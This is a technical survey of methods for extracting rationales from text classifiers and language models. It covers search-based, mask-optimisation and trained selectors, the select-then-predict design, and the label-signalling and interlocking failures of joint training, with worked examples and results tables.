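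The search method is also partly responsible. It tries many fragments and keeps those on which the model stays confident, so it tends to find fragments that the model handles badly. The result shows how the model treats the word "did", but it doesn't show that "did" determined the answer to the full question. In the question-answering task, the search never reduced the passage, so the model may have answered mostly from that. Submitting the passage with an empty question would test this. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment classification, where the model has no second text to rely on.

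The order of removal is also unstable. In one question, removing a single unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

Feng and colleagues further trained the models to be correct on full inputs and uncertain on reduced ones. Accuracy on full inputs barely changed, and the remnants became longer and more sensible. In one example, the remnant changed from "Did" to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened inputs did not have this effect. However, the better rationales describe the retrained model, so they don't help explain the original one.

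### Learning a mask by gradient descent

Removing words one at a time is slow and can lead the search astray. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, adjust all the words at once. Their method, MaRC, gives each word i a mask value λᵢ between 0 and 1 and blends the word's embedding xᵢ with an uninformative one, bᵢ:

x̃ᵢ = λᵢxᵢ + (1 − λᵢ)bᵢ

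For b they use the padding token, which fills unused space in a model's input. The complement x̃ᶜ swaps the two weights, so it contains whatever the mask hides. For a class c, gradient descent then minimises

−log P(c | x̃) + log P(c | x̃ᶜ) + Ω_λ + Ω_σ

The four terms impose these conditions:

- The words that are kept should produce the class (sufficiency).
- The words that are hidden should not produce it (comprehensiveness).
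- Ω_λ, a multiple of the squared average of the mask values, keeps the rationale short.
- Ω_σ favours unbroken phrases over scattered words.

To form phrases, the method gives each word a weight wᵢ and a width σᵢ. The word adds wᵢ × exp(−d²/σᵢ) to the score of any word d places away, and a sigmoid function turns each word's total score into its mask value. With a width of 2, a word adds 61% of its weight to the score of each immediate neighbour and 14% to the score of each word two places away. Ω_σ rewards large widths, but a width can still shrink where a sharp boundary works better.

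The comprehensiveness term gives MaRC a different goal from backward search. In the six-word review, it would push the mask to keep both "superb" and "not boring", because either one, if left in the complement, would be enough to produce the class. MaRC therefore returns one longer rationale that combines the evidence, while backward search returns separate alternatives.

Brinner and Zarrieß call the method model-agnostic because it works with many kinds of neural network. But it needs gradients at the input and has to feed blended embeddings into the network, so query access is not enough. Finding a single rationale takes hundreds of passes through the network, which is two to three minutes for BERT-base, a fairly small language model.

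They tested it on a BERT classifier of film reviews and compared its rationales with those of human annotators. It had the highest score for matching whole phrases, but that score was still low, at 0.163 compared with 0.125 for the next best method. It also had the highest F1 score for matching individual words, at 0.473, but this means little because a rationale containing the entire review would score about 0.48. Such a rationale would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.314, since the annotators had marked 31.4% of the words.

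Brinner and Zarrieß write that only Shapley value sampling beat their method, MaRC, on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. In their results, two other methods also scored slightly better, one on each measure. LIME came close to MaRC on comprehensiveness (0.496 compared with MaRC's 0.518) with only 50 queries per review, a hundredth of its default. Removing the complement term from MaRC's objective lowered comprehensiveness to 0.304. Removing the phrase term raised it slightly, to 0.535, but cut the phrase-matching score to 0.091. The preference for phrases therefore makes the rationales more like human ones, but not more faithful.

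### One selector for every text

The methods described so far start from scratch with each text. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, which trains a selector once and then uses it on any text. L2X keeps the black box fixed, unlike systems that train a selector and a classifier together.

L2X looks for the k words that carry the most information about the black box's output. Let X be a random text, Y a label drawn with the probabilities that the black box gives for X, and X_S the selected words. The mutual information between the words and the label is

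I(X_S; Y) = E[log P(Y | X_S)] + H(Y)

where E is an average over texts and labels, and H(Y) = −E[log P(Y)] is the uncertainty about the label before seeing any words. H(Y) is the same for every selector, so only the other term matters. But P(Y | X_S) is the black box's average output over all texts that yield the same selection, which nobody can calculate in practice. L2X replaces it with a predictor Q, a neural network that guesses the black box's output from the selected words. For any selection,

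E[log P(Y | X_S)] − E[log Q(Y | X_S)] = KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ 0

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far Q is from P. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are identical. Therefore

I(X_S; Y) ≥ E[log Q(Y | X_S)] + H(Y)

Training the selector and Q together to maximise the right-hand side raises a lower bound on the mutual information. For example, suppose the black box is always certain and labels half of all reviews positive, so H(Y) is ln 2, or 0.69. If Q always gives the black box's label a probability of 0.9, the bound is ln 0.9 + 0.69 = 0.59, so the selected words carry at least 85% of the available information.

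Gradient descent cannot adjust an all-or-nothing choice of words, so during training L2X uses weights that are close to 0 or 1. It adds random noise to each word's score, divides the results by 0.1 and converts them into weights that sum to 1. Because of the division, a word whose score after noise is 0.3 higher than another's gets about 20 times its weight. L2X does this k times and keeps each word's largest weight. Once trained, it picks the k words with the highest scores.

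Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a neural network that classified film reviews averaging 231 words. Given only the ten words L2X selected, the network produced its original label for over 90% of reviews. People who saw the ten words agreed with the network's label 84.4% of the time. Chen and colleagues give no scores for other methods on these reviews, so it is unclear how much these results are due to L2X and how much to the ease of the task. L2X did best on two of four artificial datasets where the relevant features were known, and was among the best on the other two.

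*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that Q is implicitly a surrogate of the black box, and that the objective measures mutual information only if Q equals the true conditional probability. If Q is a poor match, the selector learns to pick words that are useful to Q.

Even with a perfect Q, L2X could also select words that the classifier ignores, because in training it queries the black box only on complete texts. This avoids the strange inputs that masking creates, but L2X never tests how the output changes when a word is missing. For example, if a classifier relies on scores like "8/10", and high scores nearly always come with warm praise, L2X could select the praise. The selector also reads the whole text, so its choice of words can itself signal the label to Q.

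### Sentences for closed language models

L2X needs probabilities, which many commercial language models do not return. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains a selector for models that return only text. Given a prompt and one sentence of the response, the selector picks the prompt sentences that influenced that response sentence, so it explains generated text rather than a class label.

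The black box is replaced by an energy function E(x, y), a neural network that outputs a low number if response y fits prompt x and a high number if it doesn't. It learns from 20,000 prompts and responses from the target model. For each real pair, training minimises

−log [h(x, y) / (h(x, y) + Σ h(x′, y′))], where h(x, y) = exp(−E(x, y)/0.1)

The sum is over false pairs. If a real pair has an energy of 0.1 and a single false pair has 0.4, the fraction is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. With equal energies, the loss would be 0.69.

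Some of the false pairs combine the prompt with an answer by a person or another language model, which teaches the network the target model's style. Others combine part of one prompt with part of the response to a different prompt, which teaches it which sentences belong together. Adding these mismatched pairs greatly improved the results when Rezaee and colleagues tested whether the network ranked the prompt sentence that a response was based on above another sentence on the same topic. It did so in 95.4% of cases after training on both kinds of pair, but in only 57.2% after training on the style pairs alone.

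The selector then learns to minimise

E(selected sentences, target) − E(other sentences, target) + a penalty for selecting many sentences

These conditions are the same as in MaRC, except that the energy function replaces the classifier. Occasionally during training, the target model can also generate new answers from prompts containing only the selected sentences, and these answers are used to update the energy function. Rezaee and colleagues consider this step optional for standard benchmarks.

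To test the selector, they had Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B write short biographies from lists of facts. They then prompted each model again, once with only the selected facts and once with only the others, and measured how much better the selected facts preserved the target sentence. The table shows this difference under three measures of preservation, with Llama's result before Gemma's.

| Method | New text implies the sentence | Similar meaning | Probability of the sentence |
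|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based selector | 0.108, 0.228 | 0.023, 0.023 | 0.124, 0.204 |
| LIME on sentences | 0.131, 0.250 | 0.301, 0.298 | 0.421, 0.421 |
| Matching strings of text | 0.060, 0.180 | 0.240, 0.247 | 0.725, 0.725 |
| Random selection | −0.244, −0.283 | −0.107, −0.152 | −0.180, −0.130 |

The selector did much better than chance, but LIME beat it on all three measures, and simple string matching, which looks for facts that share wording with the sentence, beat it on two. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this to overlapping words and treat implication as the best measure. The task favours string matching because the biographies restate the facts, but the last column uses the model's probability of writing the sentence, which is direct evidence of influence, so the gap there is hard to dismiss.

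Rezaee and colleagues explained the responses of only one closed model, GPT-4o-mini. For these responses, they compared the selections with the judgments of five language models, including GPT-4o-mini itself. The selector's top sentence was among those the judges ranked highest in 64% to 75% of cases. This agreement measures plausibility, so the study provides no direct evidence that the selections are faithful for a closed model.

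### The cost of searching and the cost of training

Backward search takes n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 queries to find the first rationale in a text of n words. For a film review of 231 words, that is 26,796 queries. Submitting them in batches saves time but does not reduce their number. Training L2X on 25,000 reviews takes 25,000 queries if the black box's outputs are stored. A single backward search can therefore take more queries than training a selector that can be used on every future review.

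| Method | Queries for training | Queries per text | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward search, 231 words | 0 | 26,796 for one rationale | Scores |
| LIME, default settings | 0 | 5,000 | Probabilities |
| MaRC | 0 | Hundreds, with gradients | Gradients |
| L2X, film reviews | 25,000 | 0 | Probabilities |
| Energy-based selector | 20,000 | 0 | Text |

Rezaee and colleagues calculate that their selector requires fewer queries overall than LIME after 20 prompts, since LIME used 1,000 queries for each. Their prompts had about 15 sentences, and a backward search over that many takes only 120 queries, so the selector would need 167 prompts to match it. Training the selector also took about 30 hours on two graphics processors, and each new target model requires a new selector.

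The extra queries in backward search test its rationale on the classifier, whereas a trained selector's rationale is an untested prediction. If the classifier returns scores, testing the selector's rationale takes only two more queries, one with the rationale alone and one with the rationale removed. Someone with thousands of texts to explain could therefore use a trained selector for all of them, run these two queries on each, and save the full search for the texts whose rationales fail.

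## Classifiers that select a rationale before they predict

Backward search, MaRC and L2X look for rationales for the decisions of a trained classifier, and the user then has to check whether those rationales are faithful. The alternative is to build the classifier from a selector, which picks a few words, and a predictor, which uses only those words as input. Lei and colleagues introduced this design for neural networks in 2016, calling the selector the generator and the predictor the encoder.

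### The selector, the predictor and the cost

The selector assigns each word a probability and then draws a mask z, with 1s for the selected words and 0s for the rest. In the simpler version, it draws each value independently. In the recurrent version, each word's probability also depends on the earlier selections.

Nobody marks the right words for the selector. Both parts learn together from the true labels, by minimising the average of

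cost(z) = (prediction − label)² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is a squared error because the labels in the main experiment were beer ratings, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The second term penalises length by counting the selected words. The third penalises broken phrases by counting how often the mask switches between 0 and 1. Without these penalties, the selector could pass on the whole text.

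Suppose the text is "Pours a lovely deep amber but tastes flat". One mask selects "lovely deep amber", and another selects "lovely", "amber" and "flat".

| Mask | Words selected | Switches | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.0021 |
| 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.0039 |

The penalties are calculated with λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, which are among the values Lei and colleagues used. The difference of 0.0018 is about a fifth of the mean squared error of their best full-text model, which was 0.0087. The scattered words would therefore have to improve the prediction noticeably to be worth selecting.

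### Why sampling blocks ordinary gradients

Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. This doesn't work for a mask of 0s and 1s. If the selector raises a word's probability from 0.60 to 0.61, the sampled mask usually stays the same, and so does the loss, but occasionally the word jumps from unselected to selected. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (Wu, 2022) reviews this problem for discrete choices in general.

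The average cost over all possible masks does change smoothly, because it depends on the probabilities:

E[cost] = Σ_z p(z) × cost(z)

But a review of 145 words, the average length in the beer data, has about 4.5 × 10⁴³ possible masks. Lei and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient from a few samples. Let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to the selector's parameters. For any given mask, the cost does not depend on those parameters, so

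∇E[cost] = Σ_z cost(z) × ∇p(z)

The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log p(z) = ∇p(z)/p(z), which means that p(z) × ∇log p(z) can replace ∇p(z):

∇E[cost] = Σ_z p(z) × cost(z) × ∇log p(z) = E[cost(z) × ∇log p(z)]

The result is again an average over masks, so one can estimate it by drawing a few masks and averaging cost(z) × ∇log p(z). This method, called the score-function estimator or REINFORCE, requires the value of cost(z) for each sampled mask but not its gradient with respect to z.

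The estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. Take a text with a single word, which the selector picks with probability 0.5. Suppose the cost is 0.1 if it picks the word and 0.5 if it does not. If the parameter is the log-odds of selection, the slope of log p(z) is 0.5 when the word is selected and −0.5 when it is not. The two possible estimates are

selected: 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.05
not selected: 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25

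The sampled gradients average −0.10. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so on average it correctly makes the word more likely to be selected. But half the samples give a gradient of +0.05, which makes the word less likely to be selected.

Wu describes a standard remedy, subtracting a baseline from the cost. With a baseline of 0.3, the estimates become −0.2 × 0.5 and 0.2 × (−0.5), both −0.10. The baseline does not change the average estimate because ∇log p(z) averages to zero. In a real text, it reduces the noise but does not remove it, because every word's estimate uses the same total cost and is therefore affected by all the other selections. Lei and colleagues mention such techniques only as a possible improvement.

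### The beer reviews

The main experiment used reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website whose users rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste separately. Lei and colleagues trained one model per aspect. People had marked which aspect each sentence was about in 994 test reviews. The table shows precision, the percentage of selected words that were in a sentence about the right aspect. The methods selected 13% to 14% of the text for appearance and 7% for the other two aspects in the table.

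| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector, independent choices | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Selector, recurrent | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

A precision of 96.3% is impressive for a system that learned only from ratings. But the annotations cover whole sentences, so selecting "the" in a sentence about colour counts as much as selecting "amber". Precision also doesn't measure how many relevant words the selector missed, so a selector that picked one relevant word per review would score 100%.

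The measure also assumes that a good rationale is one a person would choose. Dai and Goebel (2026) object in *Learn from A Rationalist* that a rationale no person would choose, such as the hospital's name on a radiology report, can correctly expose a bias in the training data.

The choice of training data helped too. Ratings of different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%, because people who like a beer tend to like everything about it. Lei and colleagues therefore trained each model on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews chosen to weaken this correlation, and left out taste because they couldn't weaken its correlation with the other aspects enough. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan and Yu, 2025) reports a precision of only 32.4% for appearance when the same design was used on the original, correlated reviews and selected 10% of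 the text. Other details of the training also differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Lei and colleagues' 96.3% depended heavily on the selection of reviews.

### Masks that allow ordinary gradients

Later methods avoid the score-function estimator by drawing noise from a distribution that doesn't depend on the selector's parameters, then calculating the mask from that noise and the selector's outputs. For a given draw of noise, the mask changes smoothly as the parameters change. Wu notes that this usually gives less noisy gradients, because it uses the slope of the loss and not just its value.

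Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, have the selector output two positive numbers, a and b, for each word. Their method then proceeds as follows:

1. It draws a number u evenly between 0 and 1.
2. It calculates k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), which also lies between 0 and 1.
3. It stretches k to a slightly wider range, for example with t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
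4. It sets the mask value to 0 if t is negative, to 1 if t is above 1, and to t otherwise.

With a = b = 0.5, draws of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give mask values of 0, 0.575 and 1. The mask value is exactly 0 in about 16% of draws and exactly 1 in about 21%. These probabilities have a simple formula, so the method can calculate the expected length of the rationale and adjust the penalty during training until that length reaches a chosen share of the text.

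When Bastings and colleagues' model selected 13% of the text, its precision for appearance was 98.1%, compared with 94.8% for their own version of the 2016 model. The improvement was larger for palate, from 80.5% to 89.8%. They also tested the models on sorting single sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Using about 40% of the words, their model was right 45.8% of the time and the 2016 design 42.2%. A model that read all the words was right 47.4% of the time.

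One drawback is that mask values between 0 and 1 can remain after training. Bastings and colleagues count every word with a nonzero value as selected, so the rationale does not show when a word reached the predictor at only part of its normal strength, such as 0.575.

*Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) reports that most current systems sample the mask with Gumbel-softmax. These systems add noise to the scores much as L2X does, but they choose between "select" and "skip" separately for each word, and they can change the temperature, the number that divides the noisy scores, during training. If the noisy score for "select" is 0.6 higher than the one for "skip", the probability of "select" is 0.53 at a temperature of 5 and 0.998 at a temperature of 0.1. High temperatures give steadier gradients, and low temperatures give choices closer to 0 or 1. Dai and Goebel therefore lower the temperature from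 5 to 0.1 during training.

They also use a "straight-through" version, which rounds the mask to 0s and 1s to make the prediction, so the predictor never receives a partly selected word. The gradient is calculated from the unrounded values. This mismatch biases the gradient, but Wu reports that such estimators work well in practice.

### Training in separate stages

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid the problem by not training the two parts together. Their method, FRESH, has three stages:

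1. It trains an ordinary classifier on full texts and uses it only to score the importance of each word, for example by attention weights or gradients.
2. It turns the scores into a rationale, either by taking the highest-scoring words or by taking the unbroken passage with the highest total. Optionally, it trains a separate selector to reproduce these choices.
3. It trains a new classifier on the rationales alone.

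The importance scores do not need to be faithful to the first classifier, because a new classifier in the third stage makes the final predictions. FRESH therefore doesn't explain the first classifier, so a hospital couldn't use it to learn how its existing model works.

The table shows average F1 scores for the better variant of each method. The rationales contained 10% of each trial abstract, 30% of each film review and 20% of the other texts.

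| Task | Full text | Lei and colleagues' design | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Results of clinical trials | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Questions about a passage | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH's scores also varied much less with the random seed. On single sentences, they ranged from 0.80 to 0.82, while those of the 2016 design ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. The best run of the 2016 design was therefore better than any run of FRESH, but training it only once could produce a model no better than guessing.

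The comparison may be unfair to the older design, because Jain and colleagues rebuilt it with BERT in place of its original recurrent networks. Yuan and Yu found that this change makes its rationales worse. On the correlated beer reviews, the F1 score for matching human annotations of aroma fell from 41.8 to 32.0. They blame BERT's final layers, which represent all the words in a text so similarly that the selector cannot easily tell them apart.

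Jain and colleagues also asked people to classify 100 film reviews from the rationales alone. People were right 92% of the time with unbroken passages chosen by FRESH and 84% of the time with random passages of the same length. On questions about a passage, the figures were 69% and 65%. A rationale that is enough for a correct answer may therefore be little better than a random extract, especially when it contains 30% of the text.

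### What selecting first guarantees

Let s(x) be the mask that the selector chooses for a text x, and let h be the predictor. The system's output is

f(x) = h(s(x) · x)

where the product keeps the selected words and blanks out the rest. The design guarantees that if the mask stays the same, no change to an unselected word can change the output. This is more than LIME or a trained selector like L2X can promise about an existing classifier.

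But x appears twice in the formula, and the guarantee covers only the second appearance. An unselected word can still affect the output by changing the mask. In the film review from the start of this report, suppose the selector picks "so good together" if the review contains "8/10" and "the middle hour drags" if it contains "3/10". The predictor then labels the first phrase positive and the second negative. Changing the score from 8 to 3 would reverse the label, although the score appears in neither rationale. Both rationales would satisfy the guarantee without showing the reader what had determined the label. Joint training can reward selectors for signalling the label in ways like this.

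Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot explain why the selector chose a rationale or how the predictor uses the words it receives. A user can investigate the first question by editing unselected words and running the whole system again. If the label changes, the original rationale left out something that affected the prediction.

The guarantee also depends on how the system removes unselected words. It has to blank them out before a network mixes information between words. Inside a transformer such as BERT, the numbers that represent one word can contain information about any other word in the text, so masking at a later layer would let information about unselected words reach the predictor. Dai and Goebel blank out the words at the input, but each selected word keeps its original position, so the predictor also receives information about where that word was in the text.

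The predictor must also be unable to see the rest of the text. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) describes a system in which one model extracts sentences from a report and a separate classifier makes the prediction. The classifier receives either the extracted sentences alone or the sentences together with the full report. Only the first version guarantees that the prediction depends on the extracted sentences alone.

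### The cost in accuracy

A predictor that is given a tenth of the text will usually make more mistakes than one that is given all of it. How many more depends mainly on how the evidence is distributed in the text. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, FRESH's score fell by 0.01 on film reviews, which repeat their verdict many times, but by 0.09 on single sentences. Those sentences average 17 words, so a 20% rationale contains only three or four words.

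Smaller networks lose more accuracy. Dai and Goebel trained three sizes of BERT to classify film reviews, cut to 256 tokens, with rationales of about 25 tokens. They also trained the two smaller models to imitate the largest one's selections and predictions. The table shows accuracy averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Full text | Rationale only | Rationale only, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 91.4% | 91.2% | (teacher) |
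| BERT Small | 88.9% | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| BERT Mini | 87.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |

The largest model lost almost no accuracy when it predicted from a rationale. With a teacher, the smaller models did better on a tenth of the text than they had on all of it without one. This doesn't show that reading less helps, because a full-text model might also have improved with the same teacher. Accuracy fell much more on images, where the evidence is more spread out. The smallest image network's accuracy at sorting pictures into 20 classes fell from 90.3% to 64.5% when it used only 15% of each picture.

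Selection can improve results when most of a text is irrelevant. Lei and colleagues also applied their method to finding similar questions on a technical support forum. Rationales containing about 12% of the words scored 54.6 on a measure of ranking quality, compared with 53.0 for the full body of the question. The title written by the user scored 60.0 on its own.

### Self-training on the full text

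Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, avoid the loss of accuracy by giving up the guarantee. They train a single transformer that reads the whole text and returns a label and a mask for each class. Mask values lie between 0 and 1, and they are computed with the same formula as in MaRC, which favours unbroken phrases.

In each training step, the model first learns to classify the unaltered text in the ordinary way. The method then makes two altered copies for the correct class c, one that fades out the words outside the mask and one that fades out the words inside it. It runs both copies through the same model and adds

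−log P(c | words in the mask) + max(0, P(c | other words) − α)

to the loss, along with penalties for long and broken masks. The second term stops mattering once the other words give the class a probability below α. These terms train the model to produce better masks but not to classify the altered copies. The classifier therefore does not adapt to its own rationales, as it does in joint training.

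The self-trained model produces its label and masks in one pass through the network, while MaRC needs hundreds. The table gives results for film reviews. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both drops in the correct class's probability, averaged over rationales of 19 different lengths. A lower score is better for sufficiency, and a higher score is better for comprehensiveness.

| Method | Classification F1 | F1 against human rationales | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
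|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector and predictor trained jointly | 0.930 | 0.508 | −0.024 | 0.210 |
| MaRC | 0.965 | 0.423 | 0.036 | 0.478 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.965 | 0.426 | −0.029 | 0.827 |
| Self-training | 0.975 | 0.544 | −0.029 | 0.851 |
| Training on human rationales | 0.980 | 0.626 | 0.001 | 0.638 |

MaRC and Shapley value sampling explain the same standard classifier, so their classification scores are equal. Self-training did slightly better than that classifier, but Brinner and Zarrieß attribute this to chance differences between training runs. The safer conclusion is that self-training, unlike joint training, did not reduce accuracy.

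The results were less uniform on a harder task, identifying which hypotheses 954 papers on invasive species addressed. Self-training again had the best comprehensiveness, at 0.697, but its sufficiency of 0.088 was worse than most other methods'. Its loss function rewards almost exactly what these two tests measure, which gives it an advantage over methods with other objectives.

Brinner and Zarrieß argue that their rationales are more faithful than those of jointly trained models because they explain the classification instead of determining it. The test results support this on average. But the classifier reads every word, so for any single text it may have used words outside the mask. Users of this method therefore have to test its rationales, as they would with LIME or MaRC.

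### Training on rationales that people marked

When annotators have marked rationales, the selector can learn from them directly. Jain and colleagues tried this with annotations for 20%, 50% and 100% of the training examples. On the clinical trials task, the annotations improved FRESH's predictions a little and the 2016 design's considerably, though the 2016 design's results still varied a lot between runs. On the task of answering questions about a passage, the annotations helped neither method.

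Human annotations have a clearer effect on which words the model selects. They make rationales more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. In Brinner and Zarrieß's comparison, the model trained on human rationales agreed best with people on individual words, scoring 0.626 on film reviews and 0.509 on the papers about invasive species, where self-training scored 0.416. But its comprehensiveness was 0.638 on the reviews and 0.396 on the papers, lower than self-training on both tasks. It had learned to mark the words that people consider important, but its predictions depended less on the words it marked than they did with self-training.

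Training on human rationales also teaches the selector the annotators' habits. Annotators marked only 7.2% of the words in the film reviews used for training, as Brinner and Zarrieß report in their work on MaRC, while a later group marked far more of the test reviews. The model trained on the sparser annotations matched the later group's phrases slightly less well (0.169) than the self-trained model (0.195), which used no human rationales.

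## How joint training produces misleading rationales

Suppose a selector and a predictor learn together from film reviews, and every review contains both a comma and a full stop. The selector picks the comma from each positive review and the full stop from each negative one.

| Review | Label | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Superb cast, clever script. | Positive | , |
| Dull, and far too long. | Negative | . |

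The predictor learns that a comma means "positive" and a full stop means "negative", so it is always right. But the rationale does not show why the first review is positive. To choose the right mark, the selector must already have classified the review using words that it then leaves out of the rationale.

### Label signalling

In this failure, called label signalling, the selector conveys the label through its choice of words, regardless of their meaning. The usual training objective can favour it. With the penalties from the beer example in the previous section, selecting a comma in the middle of a text adds a penalty of 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0015, while selecting "lovely deep amber" adds 0.0021. If both lead to a perfect prediction, the comma gives a lower value of the training objective, which is being minimised.

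Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, call this problem degeneration. They point out that it can affect any design of this kind if the selector can guess the label. In their simplest example, the selector picks the first word of a text for one class and the last word for the other. They also found degeneration in trained models. One review described a beer's appearance as "pretty gross", but the rationale was ". looks", "no" and "no".

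*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) proves that signalling needs very little text. If the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than features, and the objective penalises each extra feature, then the best solution selects at most one feature. Larger selections can also convey degrees of confidence. A 145-word review has 497,640 possible selections of three words, enough to encode a probability to five decimal places.

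They demonstrated this with L2X, the trained selector described earlier, on images of handwritten digits. L2X and its predictor classified 96.0% of the images correctly from a single pixel. One pixel's brightness cannot distinguish ten digits, so the predictor must have relied on which pixel L2X chose.

To detect signalling, Jethani and colleagues train a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on images in which each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden, regardless of the image. Which features are visible therefore carries no information about the label, so EVAL-X can learn only from their values. After training, it predicts labels from the features that the selector under test has chosen. In the table, REAL-X is Jethani and colleagues' own remedy, and the other three methods train the selector and predictor jointly.

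| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's 11.4% is close to chance. Training a new predictor on L2X's own selections would not have exposed the problem, because the new predictor would have learned the same code.

REAL-X prevents the code from forming. It trains its predictor only on random selections, and its selector to pick features from which that predictor gets the right answer. REAL-X still lost 7 points under EVAL-X, whose predictor is trained the same way, so the selector had probably adapted to quirks of REAL-X's predictor.

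EVAL-X may also score short rationales too low. Its training images have about half their pixels visible and almost never only a few, so a low score can result from unfamiliar inputs as well as from signalling. For rationales that contain a tenth of a text, training the evaluator on random selections of many sizes would be better.

Signalling can be harder to spot when the selected features are relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. If a blood test for troponin is abnormal, images of the heart may be the best guide to the risk of death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can read the troponin result and select only the appropriate image. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which image it receives, so troponin never appears in the rationale. In artificial data with a feature like this, the jointly trained methods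 selected that feature in 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X always did.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, define encoding in terms of conditional dependence. Roughly, a rationale encodes the label if the fact that its words were selected adds information about the label beyond what the words themselves contain. In the film example, half of all reviews with a comma are positive, but all reviews whose comma is selected are positive.

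### A poor start that reinforces itself

Joint training can also settle on poor words when the selector isn't using them as a code for the label. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) analyses this with a toy example in which each text has two sentences and the first is more informative. The loss depends on which sentence the selector picks and which one the predictor has learned to read.

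| | Predictor trained on first sentence | Predictor trained on second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks first | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks second | 20 | 2 |

If the selector starts with the second sentence, the predictor learns to use that one, and the loss is 2. Switching only the selector to the first sentence would raise the loss to 10, because the predictor has not been trained on that sentence. Switching only the predictor would raise it to 20. Both would have to switch together to reach the best loss of 1.

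Shifting gradually from the second sentence to the first does not help either. Let π be the probability of picking the first sentence. The average loss is 20 − 19π with the first predictor and 2 + 8π with the second. Even if the better predictor is used at each value of π, the loss rises from 2 at π = 0 to 7.3 at π = 2/3 before it falls to 1 at π = 1. This curve is concave because it is the minimum of straight lines, and Yu and colleagues prove that the training objective has the same property in general. Gradient descent can therefore get stuck at π = 0, even though the loss is lower at π = 1. The loss would not rise in between if the predictor had learned to read both sentences, but a predictor learns nothing about sentences it never receives.

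Their remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that reads the whole text, with each part weighted by the selector's attention. The selector learns from this predictor, and a penalty keeps the two predictors' outputs close. After training, only the predictor that reads the rationale is used.

Two experiments tested A2R on beer reviews. The first gave the predictor a poor start by training it on only the first sentence of each review for 10 or 20 passes through the data. That sentence is usually about appearance, while the task was to predict the rating for aroma or palate. The second put a comma before 80% of the positive reviews and 20% of the negative ones, and a full stop before the rest. The table shows how often each method selected the first sentence and its F1 score against human annotations. "Standard" is Lei and colleagues' design.

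| Setting | First sentence: standard | First sentence: A2R | F1: standard | F1: A2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 10 passes | 14.5% | 10.4% | 61.5 | 69.2 |
| Aroma, 20 passes | 80.5% | 41.5% | 11.0 | 46.3 |
| Palate, 10 passes | 63.9% | 27.5% | 5.5 | 45.5 |
| Palate, 20 passes | 100.0% | 97.0% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Aroma, added punctuation | 99.9% | 29.8% | 3.4 | 53.2 |
| Palate, added punctuation | 100.0% | 29.6% | 0.6 | 43.5 |

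A2R usually helped a lot, but it failed on the palate aspect after 20 passes. A version that learned from attention alone also failed there, so Yu and colleagues suspect that the predictor had become too fixed to keep learning. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) notes that A2R is not guaranteed to escape interlocking.

The failure was hard to detect from accuracy. After 20 passes, the standard design always selected the first sentence but still predicted 75.6% of palate ratings correctly, probably because the ratings of different aspects are correlated.

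### Correlations that are really in the data

Unlike the comma in the film example, the added punctuation predicts the label in the full texts. A classifier that relied on it would have learned a real pattern in the dataset, and a rationale that contained it would be faithful. EVAL-X would learn the same pattern, so it would not flag the rationale. If the pattern is undesirable, as it is here, the solution is to change the data or train the classifier to ignore it.

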